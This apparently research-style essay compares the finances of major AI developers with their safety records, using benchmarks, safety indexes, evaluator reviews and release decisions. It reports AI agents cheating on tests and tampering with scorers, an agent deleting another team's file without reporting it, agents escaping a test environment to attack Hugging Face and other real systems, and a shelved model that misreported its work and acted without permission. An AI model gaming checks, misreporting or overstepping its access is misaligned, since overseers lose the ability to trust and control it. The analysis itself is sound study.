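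At $10.9 billion a quarter, OpenAI's adjusted loss would be about $44 billion a year. In March 2026, investors committed $122 billion in a funding round that valued the company at $852 billion. That $122 billion would cover losses of this size for a little under three years. This estimate is rough because an adjusted loss isn't the same as cash spent, and OpenAI has already used some of the money. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, puts the company's stock market listing in 2027, later than had been expected, so OpenAI will depend on private investors for longer.

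### How Anthropic lost $80 billion and made money

Most of Anthropic's net loss came from convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. Suppose a company borrows $1 billion through notes that convert into 10 million shares, at $100 each. If the shares rise to $600, the notes are worth $6 billion, and a company that carries them at market value has to record the extra $5 billion as a loss, even though it has paid nobody. This loss grows as investors value the company more highly. The loss falls on the existing shareholders, who will own a smaller part of the company once the notes convert.

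The table gives Anthropic's results for the first half of 2026. The revenue, net loss and operating loss come from *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), and the other figures come from *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026).

| Measure | January–June 2026 | What it includes or leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $16.3 billion | Sales |
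| Net loss | $80.7 billion | Includes the revalued notes |
| Operating loss | $0.69 billion | Leaves out the notes but includes staff pay in shares |
| Adjusted operating income | $1.62 billion | Also leaves out share-based pay and some other non-cash costs |
| Cash from operations | $3.93 billion | Only money that actually changed hands |
| Free cash flow | About $3.45 billion | After $482 million for buildings and equipment |

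All six figures can be correct at once. The cash figures, which were positive, matter most for judging whether Anthropic could pay for safety work.

In the third quarter, Anthropic's revenue grew to $17.0 billion, but it went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to an operating loss of $567 million. Its prospectus, the document a company must publish before selling shares to the public, gave two main reasons. The company had spent $5.0 billion on computing rented at short notice, which costs much more than computing booked years ahead, and it had taken a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for a programme that matches donations. Without the donation charge, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. Dina reports that its adjusted operating margin was 15%, compared with −109% at OpenAI.

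The two companies' revenues are harder to compare because Anthropic counts all the sales it makes through cloud companies, while OpenAI counts only its share of some partner sales. Part of the gap between $17 billion and $10 billion comes from this difference in accounting.

### How much cash Anthropic has

Tully puts Anthropic's cash and short-term investments at $122 billion. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) says the company has $131 billion on hand, which may include longer-term investments. Either way, Anthropic had spent very little of the $141 billion Mowshowitz says it had raised.

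Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. Anthropic (2026) reports that it received about $91.6 billion from the public sale, at $83 a share, and another $26.0 billion from selling shares privately to seven technology companies, before fees. Adding these amounts to Tully's lower figure gives about $240 billion, not counting whatever the company earned or spent after June. The whole company was valued at $1.5 trillion at listing (Associated Press, *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company*, 2026). The shares opened 34% above the offer price, which briefly made the company worth more than $2 trillion (Constantin, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*, 2026).

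By the usual tests, Anthropic is very far from a cash shortage, but it has promised to spend much more than $240 billion.

### Computing contracts that cannot be cancelled

Published totals for Anthropic's computing commitments range from $475 billion to $900 billion, mostly because they count different things on different dates. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) gives the lowest total, which covers only purchases from cloud companies. Including leased chips raises it to as much as $750 billion. Tully's total of $630 billion covers seven large contracts.

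Anthropic's amended prospectus of 10 November gives the latest and broadest figure for its commitments, $900.9 billion in purchases and leases. Of this, $70.7 billion falls due in the year after September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). The total due before the end of 2030, including that first year, is $451.6 billion, and nearly all the rest falls due between 2031 and 2045. The $900.9 billion excludes an estimated $150 billion to $175 billion in computing payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

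Anthropic could cancel some of these contracts, but Tully calculates that 70% of his $630 billion, or $441 billion, is non-cancellable. Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion whether or not it uses the capacity, but Sean (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* that it pays only as they deliver that capacity. If a data centre opens a year late, the payments for it also start a year late.

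Contracts like these can leave even a company that has never borrowed short of cash if its models don't gain the capabilities it expected. Suppose a developer has revenue of $50 billion a year and expects its next model to double that. It commits to $60 billion of computing a year and spends $20 billion on everything else. If the model succeeds, the developer has $20 billion a year left over. If revenue stays at $50 billion, it loses $30 billion a year. If it could cancel some of the computing, it might cut its computing bill to $30 billion and break even.

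The contract works much like the fixed debt in Myers's model. If the developer fails, its suppliers will also be creditors, and they may claim what is left of the company alongside anyone its models have harmed.

If Anthropic's revenue merely stopped growing, the company would probably have years to respond. At the third-quarter rate, it would take in about $290 billion by the end of 2030, against $452 billion of committed spending. Its $240 billion would cover the gap and leave a little under $80 billion for staff and everything else over more than four years.

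A fall in revenue would be more dangerous. Kahn reports that most customers pay for what they use and can leave with little or no notice, and that signed contracts guaranteed Anthropic only about $10.8 billion of future revenue as of June. A rival with a better model could quickly take many of these customers. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said the company plans its computing around a growth forecast near the 10th percentile, which it expects to beat about nine times out of ten. That is cautious if the forecast is sound, but nobody has much experience forecasting a business whose revenue grew fourteenfold in a year.

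OpenAI has made similar spending commitments. In November 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, put them at about $1.4 trillion over eight years, and the company later gave investors a spending target of about $600 billion by 2030. OpenAI hasn't published a prospectus, so outsiders can't see how much of the committed spending it could cancel.

### What the valuations assume

Before the listing, the research firm PitchBook (2026) estimated that Anthropic would need revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030, five to seven times its third-quarter rate, to justify its earlier valuation of $965 billion. It would also have to keep 40–50% of that revenue after the direct costs of serving customers, a share PitchBook put at about 44% in the second quarter. If the share fell below 35%, PitchBook's estimate of Anthropic's value would drop by 70–81%. Investors at the listing paid a price more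 than 50% above the $965 billion valuation.

Much of that growth could in principle come from selling today's models to more people, in which case Anthropic would depend more on its sales staff than on a capability it has yet to deliver. Its existing business earned $2.08 for each dollar it spent on computing in the second quarter of 2026, up from less than 70 cents in late 2025.

Customers buy a leading developer's models partly because they are the best available, and that lasts only until a rival releases a better one. Kahn reports that in the first half of 2026 Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving customers and $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and future models. If it stopped the research, it could become very profitable, but probably only until its customers switched to a rival.

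Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as going further. He describes the core of the business plan as "closing the loop", or getting AI to do the research that produces better AI, and says Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. That is close to a textbook case of capability-dependence, and the capability is among those that most worry safety researchers. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*, describes a more ordinary risk. Demand for Anthropic's coding tools might be close to saturation, and the company could then struggle to pay for its computing however good its models were.

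### Suppliers that invest in their customers

AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC together bought $26.0 billion of Anthropic's shares privately. All seven sell computing or make the parts for it, so some of the money will come back to them as sales.

Suppose a chipmaker buys $10 billion of a developer's shares, and the developer spends the money renting computers that use the chipmaker's chips. The chipmaker reports higher sales and the developer gets its computing, but the chipmaker has in effect accepted shares as payment. Both benefit if the developer succeeds. If it fails, the chipmaker loses its investment and a large customer at the same time.

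The $26 billion from Anthropic's suppliers would pay for less than 3% of its commitments, so Anthropic does not rely mainly on its suppliers' money. Some of the risk is harder to see because the debt is not Anthropic's own. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* describes a separate company that bought Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic. That company has about $35 billion of debt, of which Broadcom guarantees $29 billion, and its lenders are relying on Anthropic to pay the rent.

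If investors lost confidence in AI generally, several developers could run short of money at the same time, including careful ones. Suppliers that have invested in these developers might help, since they have a reason to keep their customers in business. They have less reason to welcome a long pause for safety tests, unless the developers keep paying for the computers.

### SpaceX, Google, Meta and Microsoft

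xAI, which makes the Grok models, lost more than $1 billion a quarter in 2025 and is now part of Elon Musk's rocket company, SpaceX. The parent raised $75 billion when it listed in June 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). It also rents computing to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month, or $15 billion a year, under a contract that runs to May 2029. Either side can cancel with 90 days' notice, so this income is much less secure for SpaceX than Google's is for Google. Like Cruise under GM, xAI is safe from a cash shortage for as long as its parent wants to keep paying.

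The other big developers have older businesses that easily pay for their AI research. Alphabet's operating income in the third quarter of 2026 was nearly four times OpenAI's adjusted operating loss. Microsoft's net income was $101.8 billion in the year to June 2025, and Meta's was $60.5 billion in 2025. All three are spending heavily on data centres, and a disappointing model would hurt their share prices, but they could keep selling advertisements and software.

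Capability-dependent developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI have financial ties to their competitors. Google is Anthropic's rival, shareholder and supplier, and Anthropic has promised to spend at least $121.3 billion with it. Microsoft also supplies Anthropic, and held about 27% of OpenAI after it reorganised in October 2025. If a capability-dependent developer failed, its profitable rivals would lose a customer and part of an investment.

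### Who can put safety before returns?

OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, a legal form that lets directors weigh other interests against profit. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says the company's directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and its stated purpose of responsibly developing advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

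This protects directors who delay a model for safety from the complaint that they should have maximised profit, but it does little to force them to delay. In Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, only shareholders can sue over how directors balance profit against other interests, and in a listed company they need 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. A member of the public who thinks a model is dangerous has no such right. Who chooses the directors matters more than these legal rules.

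At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects and can remove a majority of the board. Its trustees are meant to have no financial stake in the company. Seven co-founders jointly control a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. The suppliers' shares carry no votes. Even if all outside investors agreed, they wouldn't have enough votes to make Anthropic release a model sooner.

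Mowshowitz finds that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and he thinks it looks more like a body for ordinary good governance than one for AI safety. The founders may well care more about safety than the trustees do. But the founders and employees own shares, so they have a financial interest in the outcome that the trustees lack.

The non-profit OpenAI Foundation appoints OpenAI's directors and can remove them. In 2025, OpenAI agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that directors would consider only its mission, not shareholders' returns, when making decisions about safety and security. As written, this rule is stronger than Anthropic's duty to balance several interests. A committee of the foundation can also halt a release.

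The OpenAI Foundation held about 26% of OpenAI after the reorganisation, a stake then worth about $130 billion, and nearly all its directors also sat on the company's board. A delay that lowers OpenAI's value also reduces what the foundation has to give away. Its directors might reasonably accept that loss, but they can't be as indifferent to the share price as they could be if the foundation owned no shares.

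Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and Microsoft are ordinary companies without a comparable outside body. Founders hold a majority of the votes at Alphabet and Meta, so they too could put safety first over investors' objections.

### Loss, cash and dependence at each developer

| Developer | Making a loss? | Short of cash? | Value resting on an undelivered capability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes, by every published measure | No, but it relies on new investment | Probably most |
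| Anthropic | A net loss and, in the third quarter of 2026, an operating loss, but an adjusted operating profit | No, though its contracts could cause a shortage later if revenue fell | Probably most |
| xAI within SpaceX | Yes in 2025, before it joined SpaceX | No, while SpaceX keeps funding it | Most of xAI's value, an uncertain part of SpaceX's |
| Google | No | No | A small part |
| Meta | No | No | Some |
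| Microsoft | No | No | Some, partly through OpenAI |

None of the six developers is short of cash today, so the findings about struggling airlines and factories don't yet apply to them. OpenAI is the most exposed if investors change their minds, because it needs their money to cover its current losses. Anthropic could manage without new investors for some years, but it has less freedom to shrink if its plans go wrong.

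Anthropic is also the hardest to classify. It belongs with OpenAI if developers are sorted by net income, but with Google if they are sorted by adjusted operating income or cash flow. In a sample of six companies, moving one from the loss-making group to the profitable group could change the result of any comparison. Sorting companies by how much their future growth depends on a model that nobody has built is more consistent, because OpenAI and Anthropic are in the same group whichever financial measure is used, but the degree of dependence is a matter of judgement.

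## Is safety practice weaker at loss-making AI developers than at profitable ones?

Outsiders now run the same tests on models from OpenAI, which is making large operating losses, and Google, whose parent is very profitable. Which company looks safer depends on the test, though OpenAI should have the weaker safety record if losses make AI developers careless.

### How often agents cheat

An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks on its own, for example by running commands on a computer. Sometimes it appears to succeed without doing the job properly, which researchers call reward hacking. The security start-up Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. One of the tracker's tests runs 20 models through 25 scenarios and reports the average share of runs in which the agent cheated.

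*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) defines cheating to include tampering with the scorer and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. One agent, asked to free up space in a shared file store, deleted a large file that another team was still using and reported nothing.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 4.1%, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. So OpenAI, the developer with the largest operating losses, had the best model, and Google, one of the world's most profitable companies, had the worst. An open model from Nvidia, the very profitable chipmaker, was also among the worst, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

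But the two Google models differ by 55 percentage points, while Neon and Astra differ by only seven. Google was rich when it trained both models, so its finances can't explain the larger gap. One of the two is an older-generation Flash model, from Google's faster, cheaper line. Anthropic's results also vary, from 4.1% to 14.1% (Claude Opus 5). Some of the smaller gaps may be due to chance, since Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 4.1%.

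In an earlier test, reported in July 2026, the AI Security Institute, a British government body, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12.6% of runs on its cybersecurity tasks, compared with 7.8% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview (Axios, *AI's alarming new skill*, 2026). The institute tested only OpenAI's and Anthropic's models (The Decoder, *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*), so the results don't show how either company compares with Google.

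Customers also notice when an agent cheats, because it hasn't done the work they paid for. Even a company that didn't care about outsiders would want to fix that. Shavell's model of a judgment-proof company predicts neglect mainly of rare disasters, so Gray Swan's tests of safeguards against chemical and biological weapons are more relevant. Gray Swan tries to trick a model into helping with such a weapon. Its attempts succeeded against GPT-6.2 Astra 1.4% of the time for chemical weapons and 2.9% for biological ones, compared with 5.7% and 6.2% for Gemini 4 Neon.

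OpenAI does better here too, but neither result is very reassuring. If attempts were independent, someone seeking help with a biological weapon would have an even chance of succeeding at least once after about 24 attempts on Astra, or 11 on Neon.

Google does better against attacks that hide instructions in material an agent reads, where Faisal reports that its newest models were among the strongest. He also notes that Gray Swan funds its public tests itself but sells private ones to AI developers.

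### How often models guess

The research firm Artificial Analysis asks models factual questions and measures how often they guess when they don't know. Its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as

wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partly right answers + questions not attempted)

If a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, gets 10 wrong and declines the other 30, its hallucination rate is 10 ÷ 40, or 25%.

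In autumn 2026 the rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for its Gemini 4 Carbon, 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. On this test, profitable Google did far better than the other two developers, and OpenAI did worst. A researcher who picked only one of the two tests could therefore appear to show either that losses make developers careless or that they don't, depending on the test.

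A model with a lower hallucination rate may also answer fewer questions correctly. Artificial Analysis publishes a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which was 54 for Gemini 4 Carbon and 48 for Claude Opus 5.5. Combined with the hallucination rates, these scores imply that Carbon gets about 59 questions in 100 right and 5 wrong, while Opus gets about 65 right and 17 wrong. A developer may have chosen to accept more wrong answers in exchange for more right ones because many customers like getting an answer, and a rich company could make the same choice.

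### What a model's score leaves out

Both tests measure models, not the conduct of the companies that make them. A model can have a fault that a careful developer didn't foresee, or test well by chance even though its developer was careless. Much of what can go wrong also happens before release.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped from their closed test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Faisal reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to fool the test's automatic scorer. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version of a model could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo's business is testing models and it wants to work inside developers, so it has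 an interest in this conclusion. Still, it's hard to see how a finished model's test score could show whether the company had contained models still in development.

### Grades for company conduct

The broadest comparison of conduct is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter control of AI. The institute collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, using 37 indicators in six areas, and seven outside experts graded each company in each area. Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which both got a C. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) gives the three companies' scores as 2.66, 2.28 and 2.01 out of 4. Meta came fourth, and xAI came seventh with a failing grade.

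Two developers that depend on investors' hopes for future models scored higher than Google and Meta, while a third scored much lower than either. The lead over Google is small, and the experts chose their own weights for the indicators. Companies also earn higher grades for openness. The index draws on a survey of the companies and attributes Anthropic's first place partly to transparency. A company that took equal care but published less would probably get a lower grade.

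The experts gave no company a grade above C− for its plans to keep control of very powerful AI.

### Safety frameworks and test reports

All five of these developers have published safety frameworks, the policies that set out which tests and safeguards a model needs. The Future of Life Institute found weaknesses in each, and they don't divide neatly between rich companies and loss-making ones:

- At OpenAI, the company's leaders can override its safety advisory group.
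- Anthropic's danger thresholds are qualitative, which leaves room for argument about whether a model has crossed one.
- It is unclear who at Google DeepMind could halt a release without the agreement of its executives.
- Meta has no way of auditing whether it follows its framework. It has also enforced an agreement not to disparage the company, which discourages staff from speaking out.
- At xAI, crossing a threshold doesn't trigger any set decision about release, so the thresholds hardly bind the company.

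xAI's fault is the most serious, because a threshold that changes nothing isn't much of a safeguard. Four of the five have also weakened earlier pledges to pause development, Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports. The four are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, so wealth hasn't protected these promises.

Safety reports are most useful if they come out with the model, before millions of people start using it. Profitable and loss-making developers have both released models without one. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its first safety report on the model about three weeks later. xAI published its report on Grok 4 about six weeks after releasing the model that summer. OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, which it said wasn't a frontier model.

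A report that appears on time can still be unreliable. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its announcement first gave the model a hallucination rate of 4.2%. A few hours later the figure was 2%, and the figure for the previous model had fallen from 12.2% to 9.4%, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI explained that it had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimate. That may well be true, but the change also made the improvement look bigger. Astra's rate went from about a third of its predecessor's to about a fifth. (These figures come from OpenAI's own testing and aren't comparable with the 59% above, which is for a later model on a different test.)

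### Which developers let evaluators in

METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, ran a pilot in February and March 2026 to find out whether AI agents used inside AI companies could start operating without human knowledge or permission. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and described how they monitored them. Anthropic and OpenAI, which rely on future models, were as open in this respect as Google and Meta, which are profitable.

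xAI is not among the participants named in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR let companies withdraw without anyone announcing it, so xAI may have left, refused or never received an invitation. METR also avoided inviting comparisons between the companies, and sometimes held back an unflattering claim that was neither solid nor central to its assessment. It explained that its work depends on good relations with the developers. Readers can therefore learn from this report that agents plausibly could have started small unauthorised operations, but not which company was most exposed.

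Anthropic went further in October, when it began giving a METR team access like an employee's, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It had also signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators, so rivals that signed may follow.

### METR's criticisms of Anthropic

METR's most detailed public criticism is of Anthropic. In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic reported a low risk of catastrophic harm from its models acting against the company's intentions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that claim for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

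Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models weren't yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They gave less credit to its safeguards and to the training meant to give the models good aims. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They had also read examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, which suggested that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence implied.

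This is a weak endorsement of Anthropic's safety practice. If the risk is low because the models are limited, it will rise as they improve unless the precautions improve too. The review was also fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing.

A second review in November drew on much more internal data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. This time Anthropic used its right to redact. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, says the company removed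 most of the evidence METR had found most informative, arguing that it could help other developers move faster. Keeping such information from rivals may be good for safety, but it also benefits Anthropic's business.

The nearest equivalent for Google and Meta is the spring pilot, in which METR reported on four companies together, and for xAI it is the safety index. Outsiders cannot tell whether METR would have found worse at these three companies with the same access.

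### Why openness can look like danger

Suppose one developer has 10 dangerous incidents in a year, and finds and reports eight of them. Another has 40, but finds and reports only four. Judged by its reports, the second developer would look twice as safe as the first, even though it had four times as many dangerous incidents. Rose had the same problem with airlines, which decided which incidents to report.

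The number of incidents a developer discloses depends partly on how hard it looks for them. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had got into other organisations' real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. The company had searched about 141,000 records of its models' work. While collecting records for METR in August, it noticed some that the search had missed, and found a fourth incident. It then widened the search to about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

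The August risk report also made Anthropic look worse than publishing nothing would have. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the report, notes that the company raised its misalignment rating from "very low" to "low". Anthropic also admitted to an eleven-month gap in its filters against chemical and biological misuse. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thought better of the company after reading the report, because he had expected mistakes at least as bad and hadn't expected Anthropic to reveal them all. He added that this assumes the company didn't leave out the worst ones.

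Companies that disclose incidents aren't always candid about them, though. In a letter to Congress, Anthropic said the break-ins were best understood as the result of the configuration mistake, not as evidence of misaligned goals, but it later walked the letter back. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) covers the episode as one of several criticisms, and Anthropic's chief executive has accepted that the company could have handled it better.

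A more open company therefore looks worse in a count of incidents and better in the safety index, so both measures distort the comparison.

### Does any pattern survive?

The table puts these measures beside each developer's finances. A dash marks a gap in the comparison, not a bad result.

| Developer | Finances | Agents that cheat | Guessing when it doesn't know | Safety index | Weak point in its framework | In METR's spring pilot? |
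|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Large operating losses | 0.8% | 59% | 2nd, C | Leaders can override safety advisers | Yes |
| Anthropic | Close to break-even on operations | 4.1–14.1% | 50% | 1st, C+ | Qualitative thresholds | Yes, with deeper access since October |
| xAI | Large losses in 2025, now funded by SpaceX | 50.9% | – | 7th, F | Thresholds don't decide releases | Not named |
| Google | Very profitable | 8.0–62.8% | 4–11% | 3rd, C | Unclear who can halt a release | Yes |
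| Meta | Very profitable | – | – | 4th | No audit | Yes |
| Microsoft | Very profitable | – | – | Not graded | – | Not named |

Profitability doesn't predict the results. The three developers with a recent history of losses include the two best performers on the index and one that failed. The same three companies depend on a capability they haven't yet delivered, so grouping developers that way doesn't predict the results any better. The most consistent result is that xAI does badly in every assessment that includes it, but OpenAI and Anthropic do much better despite having similar reasons to hurry.

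With only six companies, even a perfect split between loss-making and profitable developers would prove little. If finances had no effect on safety, the three loss-making developers would still take the bottom three places one time in 20, because there are 20 ways to choose three companies out of six. They would take either the bottom three or the top three one time in 10. The safety index covers only five of the six, so a clean split in either direction would happen there by chance one time in five. A researcher who tried five unrelated measures on all six companies would have about a 41% chance of finding at least one clean split.

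The companies also differ in ways that could easily matter more than money. People who left OpenAI, partly over safety, founded Anthropic. Elon Musk runs both SpaceX and Tesla, so xAI's low grade and the speed with which Tesla removed its safety monitors may reflect how he manages companies rather than how investors value them. Anthropic sells mostly to businesses, which have good reason to avoid an agent that deletes their files. Google makes many models, including very cheap ones, so one of them is more likely to rank near the bottom of a table.

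As with Waymo and Tesla, it would be more informative to follow one developer as its finances change. xAI is the closest example so far. Fortune (2025) reported that xAI ranked fourth in the safety index with a D in December 2025. By July 2026 it had joined SpaceX, a much larger company, and its grade had fallen to an F. A richer parent didn't bring a quick improvement. But the two editions were only seven months apart, and SpaceX listed on the stock market after the institute had stopped collecting evidence.

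## What have AI developers done when safety work threatened a release date?

Holding back a model costs a developer sales and may let a rival get ahead, so release decisions probably reveal more about its priorities than its published policies do. In 2025 several developers chose speed. In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both accepted delays for safety work, though people disagree about how much they gave up.

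### Rushed tests and late reports in 2025

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving some testers only days to look for dangerous abilities in its new models. Testers had six months with GPT-4, released in 2023, and one told the newspaper that some of its dangerous abilities had turned up only after two months. The newspaper's sources blamed competition. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work faster. Within a week of the report, OpenAI released its next model, o3. METR, which had tested o3 before its release, said it had relatively little time but still caught the model cheating on some tasks.

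After Google published its safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro late, 60 British politicians accused it of breaking a promise it had made at a 2024 summit in Seoul. Google said it had kept its commitments. A late report is less serious than a shortened test, since Google may have finished testing before the launch, but outsiders could not check whether it had. When Google launched Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, it published safety documents alongside the model.

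xAI missed its own deadline of May 2025 for a finished safety framework. It launched Grok 4 in July, a day after an existing version of Grok had praised Hitler in public posts, and didn't publish the framework until August.

None of these companies was short of money at the time, so that wasn't why they hurried. OpenAI had announced a $40 billion funding round eleven days before the Financial Times report, xAI had raised $10 billion about a week before it launched Grok 4, and Google was as profitable as ever.

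### Safeguards that depend on rivals

Some safety frameworks also let developers weaken their safeguards in response to competition. OpenAI's April 2025 framework let the company reduce its safeguards if a rival released a similarly dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI first had to confirm that the rival had done so and judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully add to the overall risk. It also had to announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Anthropic's 2024 policy had a similar clause, and Google DeepMind's 2025 framework said that the company might adopt the measures only if other developers did too.

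These clauses can reasonably be defended on the grounds that if anyone can already get help with a cyberattack from one company's model, strict safeguards on another company's model prevent little harm and may just drive customers to the careless company. But the clauses also let the least careful developer set the standard for everyone. Suppose four developers have safeguards that rate 8 out of 10, and a fifth releases an equally capable model with safeguards that rate 3. Under a clause like OpenAI's, the other four could drop to just above 3, even with no change in their finances, if they judged that this added little to the risk.

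Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it dropped a 2023 commitment to pause training if its models' abilities outran its safeguards. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that it made little sense for Anthropic to bind itself alone while competitors raced ahead. Under the new policy, Anthropic committed to a delay only if its leaders believed both that the company was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. This was another retreat by a company with plenty of cash, as Anthropic had raised $30 billion less than two weeks earlier.

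In May 2025, eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the security standard the model would need to meet so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders.

### What OpenAI's framework requires of a "Critical" model

The 2025 version of OpenAI's framework has two danger levels. A model rated "High" needs safeguards before release, and a model rated "Critical" needs them during development as well. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI hadn't yet worked out which safeguards would be enough for such a model, and said it would halt further development until it had.

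By August 2026, OpenAI had early evidence that its upcoming Astra model might be Critical. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) cites this evidence and the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face as the reasons for tightening the company's precautions. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward, and put its largest training run on hold. OpenAI also began monitoring everything its most capable models produce during reinforcement learning, aiming to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity.

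The monitoring requires about 20% more computing, so a 60-day training run would take 72 days on the same machines. OpenAI had not been using it on the model that attacked Hugging Face. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, said this was because OpenAI had underestimated what that model could do.

OpenAI said in the same announcement that it was rewriting the framework because the old one no longer fitted the systems it was building. Less than four weeks later it was selling GPT-6 Astra, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. OpenAI rates both models Critical, and the British AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that its own tests support the rating. With their safeguards switched off, both models broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every run they completed.

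OpenAI has released two models at a level where its 2025 rules called for a halt. The rules allowed work to resume once the company had specified adequate safeguards, so the releases didn't necessarily break them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes its current safeguards, including sealed environments for research, close monitoring of models that its own staff use, and filters that block misuse by customers. OpenAI says its stricter requirements are slowing releases. Still, it was revising its standard while the first model that might need it was nearly ready to sell, which gave the company an obvious interest in a standard it could meet.

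### The model OpenAI shelved

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, a Wall Street Journal story (Zeff, 2026), reports that the model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without human help. The story calls the decision a rare case of a major developer giving up a release over safety.

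Saachi Jain, who runs safety systems at OpenAI, told the Journal that the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. Jain said it was also more likely to continue tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, adds that the model had become more persistent, and that OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. The model's persistence may therefore have made it both more useful and more likely to overstep.

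OpenAI held back this better model at about the time its sales were falling short of what it had told investors. It was also making large operating losses, and in October it put its annualised revenue at about $50 billion, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month before, according to Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*. The model's absence can hardly explain the gap, because the model wasn't due until October and companies usually calculate annualised revenue by multiplying a recent month's sales by 12.

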